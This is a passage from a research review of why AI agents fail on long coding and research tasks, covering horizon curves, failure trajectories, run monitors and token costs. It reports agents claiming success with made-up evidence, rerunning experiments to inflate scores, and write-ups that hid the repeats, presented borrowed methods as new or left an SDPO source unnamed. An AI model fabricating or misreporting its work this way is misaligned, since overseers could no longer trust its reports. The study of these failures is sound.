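Part of the gap may come from the measurement. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten METR's curve. When METR's analyst replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. A 9-hour half-life predicts an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, so most of the gap disappears. But the replaced failures did happen, and a model of how agents fail should account for them. Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. A rough correction for these errors, which METR considers very uncertain, gives a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes. With that 50% horizon, the half-life model would predict an 80% horizon of about 2 hours 27 minutes, nearly twice the corrected estimate.

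The risk of failure may instead decline during a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which extends the half-life model by letting the risk rise or fall over time. A shape parameter of 1 means constant risk, and lower values mean falling risk. The parameter was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably do not have a constant half-life. With a shape parameter of 0.6, a 50% horizon of 12 hours implies an 80% horizon of 1.8 hours, close to METR's estimate. On this view, agents fail mostly near the start, perhaps because they misunderstand the task, and those that get past the start tend to finish.

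However, the same curve could appear even if the risk of failure stayed constant throughout each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 500 hours on the half of tasks that suit it and 2 hours on the rest. On 12-hour tasks, it would complete 98% of the first kind and 2% of the second, or 50% overall. On 1.5-hour tasks, it would complete 80% overall. Both overall rates match the S-shaped curve. On three-hour tasks, the agent would fail about 65% of the unsuitable ones and less than 1% of the others.

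Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper, and Zhao proved that a mixture of tasks with different constant risks can reproduce METR's curve exactly whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less. The curve therefore can't show that risk declines within a task. The low value for people has a similar problem, because the human results combine people of different ability.

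An agent's repeated runs on the same task tend to agree, which is good evidence that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Moss estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long. Some of this spread probably comes from errors in the human times. In the comments on Moss's post, a METR researcher compared two 80% horizons for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5. Moss's model gave 110 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty, while METR's method, which includes unusually hard tasks, gave 42 minutes. The first is 2.6 times the second, about the same ratio as between 3.9 hours and 1.5 hours. Moss's post had assumed that METR's figure describes the typical task, and Moss accepted that it does not.

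Long tasks could also be harder without any accumulation of errors. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes that success depends only on the hardest part of a task. A longer task has more parts, so it is more likely to include one the agent can't do. This produces an S-shaped curve with an 80% horizon a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, or 3 hours for Opus 4.6. That is still longer than the measured horizon, but closer to it than the half-life model's prediction. If this explanation is right, reducing slips on routine steps would help very little.

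One way to decide between these explanations is to run each task repeatedly, which shows how much of the variation lies between tasks. When Zhao used repeated runs to reanalyse METR's newer data, the risk of failure appeared to rise during a task for nine of the ten leading models, but for none of them when the analysis included only the tasks that METR had timed people on. The method also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps on their own, but Zhao's arithmetic experiments contradict this. Zhao therefore recommends that testers also record at fixed points whether a run is still correct, because final results alone can't show where it went wrong.

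## 1,184 failed runs: when agents go wrong and why they do not turn back

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, July 2026) examines the trajectories of 1,184 failed runs. The decisive mistake typically came about a quarter of the way through, and the most common cause was an assumption the agent had not checked. Four out of five agents then kept working without recovering. This largely supports the complaint that agents do not correct course, although the models date from 2025 and successful runs also contained many mistakes. Other studies from 2026 show that runs that will fail are hard to recognise early, and that in very large codebases agents often miss some of the code that has to change.

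### How the runs were labelled

Zhao and colleagues (in a separate paper from Zhao's hazard analysis) used Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out with terminal commands. Automatic tests check the final state of the machine, and partial work gets no credit. The study paired seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three scaffolds: OpenHands, which offers a broad set of tools; MiniSWE, which is much simpler; and Terminus 2, which gives the model a terminal to type into. The researchers kept 89 tasks that had runs from all 21 pairings. After they removed broken runs, 1,794 remained, and two-thirds of those had failed. About 71% of the runs came from CodeTracer, an earlier public collection, and the team produced the rest.

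Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then read each failed run and decided the final labels. The two agreed closely, which may be partly because they worked from the same draft.

The annotators marked three points in each failed run. The decisive error is the mistake that, in hindsight, determined that the run would fail, and it need not be the agent's first. Lock-in is the step after which the annotators saw no successful recovery from that error. The first visible sign is the first output that shows something is wrong, such as an error message.

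### A website in the wrong directory

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository, a project folder whose history Git tracks. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it with "cd". The move failed, but the terminal printed nothing. Many commands also print nothing when they succeed, so the agent assumed it was inside the repository. This was the decisive error, and checking the current directory would have exposed it.

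At step 6, the agent set up a branch and started on the site, still in the wrong directory. The annotators marked this step as the point of lock-in. Git normally reports an error when someone tries to create a branch outside a repository, but the published record shows no output, so the agent may never have received the error. It wrote every page of the site over the next 16 steps without seeing an error. At step 23, it tried to add the finished files, and Git reported that there was no repository. This first visible sign of the problem came 21 steps after the decisive error and 17 steps after lock-in.

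Someone might still have rescued this run at step 23 by moving the pages into the right folder. Lock-in describes what the agent did and doesn't mean that recovery had become impossible.

### Early mistakes, late signs

The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16. Subtracting one of these medians from another doesn't give the median gap, because each describes a separate distribution. The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was only one step. There was no gap in 39% of failed runs, while in 20% the agent had more than ten steps to recover.

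The median fatal mistake would come early even if every step were equally risky. Suppose every job took 27 steps, each step carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, and two-thirds of runs failed. Half of the fatal mistakes would then come by about step 10, because a run that has already gone wrong can't go wrong for the first time later. The observed median is only somewhat earlier than step 10.

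The first mistake can also come later in other kinds of work. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) marked the first mistake in failed runs from several tests. On Terminal-Bench, the median first mistake came at about step 7 and the median run lasted 24 steps. These results are similar to those of Zhao and colleagues, but they are only weak confirmation because both teams used runs from CodeTracer. On SWE-bench, where agents repair real faults in open-source software, the first mistake typically came past the halfway point, at a median of about step 14, with a median run length of 23 steps.

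Many of the Terminal-Bench tasks probably take an expert less than three hours. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) puts the average expert time for Terminal-Bench 2.0 at 207 minutes, but a few very long tasks can pull an average well above the typical value. Version 2.0 also has 89 tasks, though they may not be the same 89. Zhao and colleagues left out runs that timed out or broke off, so some of the longest failures are missing.

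### Beliefs that nobody checked

In 57.9% of failed runs, the annotators judged that the agent had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error but ignored, forgot or misread it. In the largest group, 30.7% of all failed runs, the agent acted on a false premise, as GPT-5 did when it assumed it was inside the repository. In another 14.9%, the agent neglected a requirement in the instructions. In the rest of the 57.9%, it misread some output, carried on despite contrary evidence or acted before making a basic check. In 32.8% of failed runs, the agent lacked the knowledge or ability for the task, and in most of the remaining 9.4%, something outside its control blocked it.

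In a second example, the evidence the agent missed was in its own terminal output. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at a particular location. It tried to use "sudo", a program that runs commands with an administrator's powers, but the terminal reported that sudo was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission, though it was already working from the administrator's account and didn't need sudo. Its next command was to create the folder and, only if that worked, use sudo to create a user group. The terminal again reported that sudo was missing, which meant that the first step had worked and the folder now existed. The agent took the message as another refusal and eventually built everything in a different place.

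Misused information was the largest category of failure for all 21 pairings of model and scaffold, with shares from 44% to 80%. A stronger model might still make fewer of these mistakes, because knowing which assumptions to check is itself a skill. Each pairing attempted each task only once, so the results don't distinguish occasional slips from mistakes the agent would make every time.

### What agents did after lock-in

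Zhao and colleagues sorted the failed runs by what the agent mostly did after lock-in. They counted every step after that point as wasted.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
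| Ran checks that could not change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

The 82% that did not give up quickly are the best evidence for the complaint that agents do not correct course. Many of these agents detected that something was wrong. The most wasteful group kept working on a problem they had noticed but misdiagnosed its cause, so their repairs were each reasonable but did not help complete the task.

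In 26% of failed runs, the agent fabricated success, meaning that it backed a claim of success with false evidence, though this was not always its main behaviour. In 84% of the runs with fabrication, it began at or after lock-in, so it was mostly a response to failure rather than a cause, but it can hide the failure.

In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, while unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 12. A visible error signal appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among runs with a signal, the agent responded before lock-in to at least one in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones.

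That gap probably overstates how inattentive the failing agents were. In the website run, the signal arrived 17 steps after lock-in, so the agent had no chance to respond in time. An agent that responds well is also more likely to succeed, so the comparison can't separate better attention from easier problems.

Noticing a mistake may not be enough to recover from it. Rahman and colleagues had language models judge from each agent's written reasoning whether it ever acknowledged its first mistake. On SWE-bench, 76% of the agents that acknowledged it went on to solve the task, as did 76% of those that did not. On Terminal-Bench, the figures were 18% and 16%. The researchers attribute the difference between the two benchmarks to feedback, which a software project's own tests usually supply and a terminal often does not. Differences in difficulty could also contribute, and the researchers describe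 their findings on recovery as provisional.

### One wrong belief or many separate errors

In the website run, the agent made one mistake and then built sixteen steps of otherwise sound work on it. A run could also fail because many small, unrelated mistakes pile up. To tell which pattern is more common, we need labels for every step, which Rahman and colleagues have for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench.

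Wrong steps cluster in the data. On SWE-bench, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. On Terminal-Bench, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Wrong steps could themselves make later ones more likely, as wrong answers did in the running-total experiment. The clustering could also come from a false belief, since every step that relies on it goes wrong, or from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, if most wrong steps occur in a few hopeless runs.

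The researchers also had language models classify each mistake as new or as a consequence of an earlier one. New mistakes made up 58% of the total in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third, so agents kept making new mistakes while a growing share resulted from earlier ones.

In about 43% of the failed runs, the annotators could not locate a first mistake. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as gradual, but every step may also have been reasonable at the time, since they counted a step as wrong only if the agent had enough evidence to know better. Zhao and colleagues worked backwards from the failure and assigned a decisive error to every failed run, so their method would find one even in a run that went wrong gradually. Agents working in a terminal often fail because they carry forward an early wrong belief, but the share of failures this explains depends on how the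 annotators define a mistake.

### Catching a failing run in time

If the fatal mistake often comes early, a monitor that recognised it could stop the run or warn the agent. Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening parts of 600 runs, half of them failures, and asking whether each had already passed lock-in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 29% of the runs that had passed that point. It raised the alarm before lock-in in fewer than 9% of failures. It caught 29% when given the task's requirements and 18% when given only the task's name. Including the requirements helped most when the agent had neglected one of them, raising the share caught from 3% to 22%.

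Other warning signs also come late. *Strained Coherence* (2026) describes a detector that looks for signs of strain in an agent's written reasoning. In one test, it flagged 16 runs, and 15 of them failed, but the first flag in those 15 came a median of 84% of the way through the run.

A monitor can also seem more useful than it is because its scores reflect how hard the task is rather than whether the run is failing. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 147,002 recorded runs to separate the two. It paired a successful run with a failed run on the same task and measured how often a monitor gave the successful one the better score. After 20,000 tokens, this happened 50% of the time, no better than chance, both for simple counts of the agent's actions and for a small language model trained for the purpose. After 60,000 tokens, the action counts reached 56%, but by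 then only 23% of the runs were still going.

This is compatible with decisive errors coming early in terminal tasks. These runs were repository repairs, where mistakes tend to come later. At 20,000 tokens, only a third of the agents in the main collection had edited any code, so many of the failing runs may not have gone wrong yet. The monitors were also small, and a larger model might have detected more.

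Srinivasan and colleagues then used the recorded runs to simulate restarts. With a budget of 75,000 tokens, they stopped the runs that scored below the median at 20,000 tokens and gave the rest of the budget to a new attempt. Success rates fell for all four combinations of model and scaffold, from 46% to 42% in one and from 29% to 21% in another. Letting the agent continue gave more successes at lower cost in 216 of the 224 combinations of budget and threshold.

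Restarting from scratch discards everything the agent has learned about the project. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) describes a system that passes the stopped run's code edits to the new attempt. It reports that this raised one model's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting without the edits raised it only to 66.8%. The timing of an intervention may therefore matter less than what the new attempt receives from the old one.

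Stopping runs that are likely to fail can save money, but not always much. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models to estimate the risk of failure from an agent's three most recent actions and their results. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, their monitor stopped 5% of GPT-5.6 Luna's failing runs and 1% of those that would have succeeded, cutting the cost per solved task by 4.5%. On part of the harder SWE-bench Pro, the cost fell by 24% for Luna, but the monitor stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cost fell by 31% and the monitor stopped 8% of such runs. Larger monitors mostly cost more than they saved. Claude Opus 5 was the best at predicting which Sonnet runs on SWE-bench Verified would fail, but using it raised the cost per solved task by 35%. Liang and colleagues did not compare runs on the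 same task, so their monitor may partly be detecting hard tasks rather than failing runs.

Run length is a poor warning sign for a similar reason. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's failed runs were 14% to 112% longer on average than its successful ones. But agents take more steps on harder tasks, which they fail more often. When different agents attempted the same task, the successful ones took more steps on average (44.0 against 39.6). A rule that stopped long runs would cut off some agents that were about to succeed.

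There was a better clue in the first ten steps. Agents that read the code before editing it solved more tasks, as did agents that spent more of their steps on checking. These habits may not cause success, because stronger models may just be more likely to have them. Each agent also behaved much the same on small and large repairs, so the habits are more useful for choosing an agent than for predicting which of its runs will fail.

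Finding the exact mistake is even harder. Rahman and colleagues gave complete failed runs to six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best of them found the first mistake in 27% of SWE-bench runs and 32% of Terminal-Bench runs, although GPT-5.5 came within three steps of it about half the time.

The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Scout, to find mistakes, and used it to choose among several finished attempts at each task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the chosen attempts succeeded 90.2% of the time, against 81.8% for the best single agent in the comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain was much smaller, from 76.8% to 78.0%. Most of Scout's training runs came from Terminal-Bench, so familiarity with that kind of task may explain part of the difference. The experiment doesn't directly test the suggestion in the paper's title that locating failures makes agents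 more reliable, because Scout scored each finished attempt for correctness and no agent used the location of a mistake to repair its work. The researchers also didn't test whether a warning during a run would help the agent recover.

### Finding the right code

The agent usually had the decisive information in front of it in the terminal tasks, but in a large codebase it has to find that information and then judge which part of the program is responsible for the problem.

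Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks that none of their 19 agents could solve, although each correct repair changed at most ten lines in one file. People had estimated that each task would take less than an hour. The strongest agents found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in ten. In ten of the 12, they failed because they misjudged where in the program's structure the repair belonged or how far it should extend.

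For example, the plotting library Matplotlib doubles the resolution of a figure on some high-definition screens. A bug made it save the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time someone saved and reloaded the figure. The correct repair was three lines that restored the original value before saving. The best agent understood the doubling but tried to prevent it by editing four files that control the display. Its mistake resembles the misdirected repairs in the terminal study. These 12 tasks also had about twice as many tests as similar tasks that every agent solved, so a partial repair was less likely to pass.

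*Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on much larger jobs. Its 100 tasks start from proposals in which open-source contributors describe a planned change before anyone writes the code. One proposal was to replace the parser, the part that works out the structure of a program, in the standard version of Python. On average, the proposal is about 5,000 words long, the system has 2.4 million lines of code, and the human solution changed about 5,500 lines across 65 files. Such a job takes far longer than three hours. The best agents, both using Claude Opus 5, completed 14% of the tasks.

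Peng and colleagues divided the blame for each failed task among stages of the work. Averaged over 28 agents, finding the relevant code accounted for the equivalent of 30.9 failed tasks out of the 100, and editing it for 25.3. The usual problem was that an agent found only some of the necessary files. Depending on the agent, agents looked at between 46% and 86% of the existing files that the human developers had changed, and all but one edited between 37% and 65% of them.

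These figures probably overstate the problem. The researchers' rules take a failed run as a sign of poor search if it changes only some of the files in the human solution. But an agent with a different but sound design might not need all of those files, and one that stopped halfway might have known about files it never got to edit.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers gave three agents a file tree and a description of the required interfaces, both taken from the human solution. Completion rates rose from 14% to 34% for Claude Opus 5, from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 1% to 17% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The extra material settled some design questions as well as showing where to work, so better search alone might not produce the same gain. Even with this help, the best agent failed about two-thirds of the tasks, so difficulty finding the right files does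 not explain many of the failures.

### How much depends on the scaffold

These studies also test Lynch's view that scaffolds cause most failures. In the terminal study, the scaffold greatly affected some models' pass rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% of its runs with MiniSWE and 40% with Terminus 2, and GPT-5's pass rate ranged from 34% to 45% depending on the scaffold. Qwen3 Coder's stayed between 29% and 31%.

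The scaffold's effect seems to shrink as models improve. On SWE-bench Verified, Mehtiyev and Assunção found a gap of 19.4 percentage points between scaffolds that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 points with Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.9 points with Claude Opus 4.5. These comparisons cover only a few scaffolds, but the results for individual tasks are consistent with them. Two agents that shared Claude Opus 4.5 had the same outcome on 93% of tasks, while pairs that shared a scaffold but used different models agreed on 47% to 88%.

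On the larger jobs set by Peng and colleagues, results varied about 2.6 times as much between models as between scaffolds. The scaffold still affected how much of a job an agent finished. With Claude Opus 5, Claude Code passed 53% of the tests for the new features and OpenCode passed 38%. Scaffolds also differed in how much computation they used. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent both completed 14% of the tasks with this model, but mini-SWE-agent generated five times as many tokens and cost 2.8 times as much.

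## Where the tokens go: long runs and Epoch AI's research test

Coding agents spend most of their tokens on reading, because the model rereads the whole history of the run at every step. This makes long runs disproportionately expensive. In a study of about 16,000 coding runs, the more expensive attempts at a task were hardly more successful than the cheaper ones, which supports the complaint that agents waste computation. Agents were wasteful in a different way in two 2026 tests of open-ended research. Given thousands of dollars to spend, they repeated experiments that could not help, dropped good ideas after weak tests, or stopped with most of their money left.

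### Why long runs are expensive

Because the log is the model's only memory, the scaffold has to send all of it again at every step, along with the instructions and the task. Suppose the instructions and task take up c tokens, and each step adds g tokens to the log, counting both the model's own text and the results it gets back. The model reads c tokens at step 1, c + g at step 2, and c + (n − 1)g at step n. Over the whole run it reads the first c tokens n times. The additions come to g × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)), and the sum in brackets equals n(n − 1)/2, so

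input tokens = n × c + g × n(n − 1)/2

If c is 10,000 and g is 2,000, a run of 27 steps uses about 1 million input tokens and a run of 100 steps uses about 11 million. The longer run has fewer than four times as many steps but uses about 11 times as many tokens. It contains only about 208,000 tokens of distinct text, but the model reads each one about 52 times on average.

The last steps use the most tokens, so continuing a run that has already failed wastes a lot of them. Among the failed terminal runs in the previous section, the median length was 27 steps and the median lock-in came at about step 12. With the same c and g, a run with those median values would use 74% of its input tokens in the 56% of its steps that come after lock-in.

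### Caching and summarising

Providers make rereading cheaper by caching. When a model processes a text, the provider stores the intermediate results. If the next request begins with the same text, the provider reuses them and processes only what is new. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that output tokens cost the most, because the model has to produce them one at a time, and that cached input tokens cost the least.

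The table applies this to the two runs above, using the prices of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Chinese outlet 量子位 lists these as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens in *GPT-5.6 Sol首批内测结果来了！同任务成本只有Fable 5一半*. The table assumes that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price, storing them is free, and the model writes 500 tokens per step.

| | 27 steps | 100 steps |
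|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 0.97 million | 10.9 million |
| Total cost without caching | $5.27 | $56.00 |
| Total cost with caching | $1.17 | $7.89 |
| Rereading as a share of the cost with caching | 39% | 68% |

Caching cuts the bill for the longer run by 86%, but the cost still grows faster than the number of steps, and rereading makes up a growing share of it.

Summarising, also called compaction, shortens the history. The scaffold has the model condense the log, then continues with the summary in its place. If it did this once, halfway through the 100-step run, and the summary took up 5,000 tokens, the run would use about 6.3 million input tokens instead of 10.9 million. The cost would fall by a smaller percentage, because most of the tokens removed are cheap cached ones.

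A summary can omit something that matters later. In the login repair, for example, it might record that the agent changed the expiry check but not why, and a later fix could then undo the change. A summary can also omit instructions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to write a research paper, with rules about its length and about how long to explore before writing. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules early on but later ignored them, and both papers exceeded the page limit. The researchers attribute this partly to instructions having less effect as the scaffold condensed the history. They did not test that explanation by running the same job without summaries.

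Summarising the oldest text seems better than deleting it. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a change to the scaffold for one of the ARC tests, which measure how well a model copes with unfamiliar puzzles. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions too. When the scaffold kept the reasoning and summarised old actions instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. Both changes happened together, so the result doesn't show how much the summaries contributed. But keeping more information can reduce the number of tokens a model writes, since a model that has lost its earlier reasoning may have to work everything out again.

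### What the extra tokens buy

Bai and colleagues provide the best measurements of token use in coding runs. They used the OpenHands scaffold to run eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, four times each on the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. An average run used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about a coding problem, and most of the extra tokens were input.

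The researchers also broke down Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost in dollars. Rereading cached text was the largest expense in every phase, despite its low price. In one run they followed step by step, this expense grew slowly and evenly, while sudden jumps in cost came from steps that added something new to the log, such as opening a file or running tests. An agent that opens a large file when it needs ten lines therefore incurs the full price of the extra text once, then the cached price in every later step.

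When the same agent ran the same task four times, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Costs are also hard to predict. About 7% of the repairs that experts thought would take a person under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair estimated at over an hour. Bai and colleagues let the models inspect the project and then asked them to predict their own token use. The predictions were usually too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, making the prediction cost more than twice as much as doing the task.

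Expensive tasks had lower success rates, probably because they were harder, so comparing a model's four runs on the same task is more informative. Success rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents also returned far more often to view and edit the same files.

These comparisons fit the earlier definition of waste as tokens that do not improve the result. The task and the model are the same each time, so a harder problem can't explain the extra tokens, but a bad start could. An agent that takes a wrong turn early needs more steps to recover, and limiting its budget would not prevent the wrong turn. That may be one reason success rates fell when Srinivasan and colleagues simulated stopping unpromising runs and starting again.

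Some models waste many more tokens than others. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. The models ranked in much the same order on the 230 tasks that all of them solved and the 100 that none of them did, so the gap seems to come from each model's behaviour. All the models tended to use more tokens on the tasks that none of them solved. The increase was under half a million for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues think that models keep retrying and rereading because they can't reliably detect when a task is beyond them.

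These models date from 2025, and most of the repairs would take a person less than an hour. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) suggests that users can influence the cost. On some tasks, a careful specification substantially reduced an agent's token use, and a cheap preliminary probe could predict what a new task would cost.

### Epoch AI's test: inventing a training method

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that some AI researchers' bills for coding agents had reached $23,000 a day. At the prices in the table, that would pay for about 2,900 runs of 100 steps, so these researchers are probably using many agents at once, or agents that run for much longer. Such bills may be worth paying if the agents can do real research. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI found that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four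 hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running finished models.

Epoch AI set a much larger task, a whole research project from the first idea to the final result. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing time on GPUs, the chips used for training models, but no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared each model's improvement with the improvement from a method in a recent paper that neither model had seen.

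*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced this human method, called SDPO. In ordinary reinforcement learning on programming problems, a model learns from a single number per attempt, which might record whether the program passed its tests. If a 200-line program crashes, the number doesn't show which line was wrong, although the computer usually also produces an error message. SDPO shows the model its failed attempt together with the message and records how its predictions for each token change. It then trains the model to make the better-informed predictions without the message, so one failed attempt provides a correction for every token in the program.

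Neither agent found anything comparable. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But the method also slowed training and seems to have been copied from earlier techniques. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the parts within the scope of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. That result may understate the underlying model's ability, because Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues point out.

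When their ideas failed, both agents spent computing time repeating almost identical training runs, which made bad methods look good. Training involves chance, so the score varies even if the method stays the same, and an agent that reports its best run benefits from luck. If the scores have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even when the method has no effect. Both models acknowledged in their reasoning that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). These runs are a clearer case of waste than the repeated file views, because they could raise the reported score but could not improve the method.

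The final write-ups concealed most of this. Fable 5's write-up briefly mentioned the repeats for some of the measurements, and Sol's left them out. Both described their methods as new and explained the mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms had little effect and the models' reasoning showed that they came from existing work. Few of the statements were false, so a reader would have had to go through the experiments to discover that the project had failed.

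Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored better, but they had probably seen the answer. Both came out after Epoch AI had built the test. Their training data likely included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of remembering its details. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its write-up, though it had searched for the name in the code it was given. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several disappointing experiments, and presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main innovation. Their results therefore can't show whether newer models have become better at inventing methods.

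The results are more informative about the practical side of research. Even with some knowledge of the method, neither model matched the original result. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Turning the right idea into a working method was therefore also an obstacle. The test covered only one problem, so it is unclear how the models would do on other inventions.

### Two research questions, two rejections

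Kirgis and colleagues had people judge the research instead of measuring a score. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written the papers to review the results as they would for a leading conference. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to design a detector for models that make predictions from tables, to flag new data that differ from what the model was trained on. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in the scaffold OpenClaw, with a budget of $3,000 for its own tokens and further credits for GPU experiments.

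The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The people running the test fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But they scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, because the agents chose their experiments badly and the evidence did not support the conclusions.

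The agents went wrong early, with plenty of time left. On the personas question, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. On the detector question, the agent tried six approaches and rejected each within 14 hours, based on small experiments. It then argued that no detector of this type could work, and kept to this conclusion for the remaining days. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, considered the conclusion a huge leap from a few failed attempts.

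Unlike many agents in the terminal study, which received no sign of trouble until it was too late, these agents received constant criticism. The scaffold let each agent send its drafts to an AI reviewer, which rejected every version over many rounds of revision and identified many of the faults that human reviewers later raised. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but never abandoned their approach. They could have started again with a fresh context window, and they routinely used helper agents with fresh context windows for other purposes. This is strong evidence that agents fail to correct course even when the criticism is explicit, at least on open-ended work. However, the agents had to submit a paper and had no option to report failure.

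The agents also managed their budgets badly, either leaving much of the budget unused or spending it too early. Opus 4.8 used just over a third of its token budget on the personas question and 40% on the detector question. One of the agents declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. When the researchers repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and left only a few hundred dollars for writing. Its paper had many of the same weaknesses.

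*InnovatorBench*, which gave research tasks to models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, found similar problems with budgets, reporting impatience and poor management of resources. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models misjudge what they can do because they learn from human writing how long work takes. For example, an agent could revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, while a person might revise it twice.

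Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to inflate results. The agents gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, and reported the negative findings. Perhaps this is because Epoch AI's task involved raising a number and theirs did not. The study covers only two questions. The reviewers had already answered both in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leading researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which they disclose as a possible bias. These problems probably don't explain the rejections, because the gap in quality was so large, but they make it hard to say how far the result applies to other research.

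### Waste and falling prices

Waste matters less if tokens keep getting cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The most expensive run of an average task costs about twice as much as the cheapest, so at that rate it would cost what the cheapest does now in just over three months. If the difference were 30-fold, this would take 16 months.

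In the best-known example of the trend, the price fell unusually fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the drop at roughly 725-fold, whereas a 13-fold annual decline would have come to about 45-fold over the same period. Earlier estimates varied just as much. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual declines from about threefold on one mathematics test to a thousandfold for some levels of performance.

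It is uncertain whether coding agents are getting cheaper at the same rate, because Roodman's five tests cover mathematics, science and games of skill, and none measures long coding runs. The figure also describes the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, not the average price of AI, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes. Someone who always uses the newest and strongest model will not see their bill fall 13-fold.

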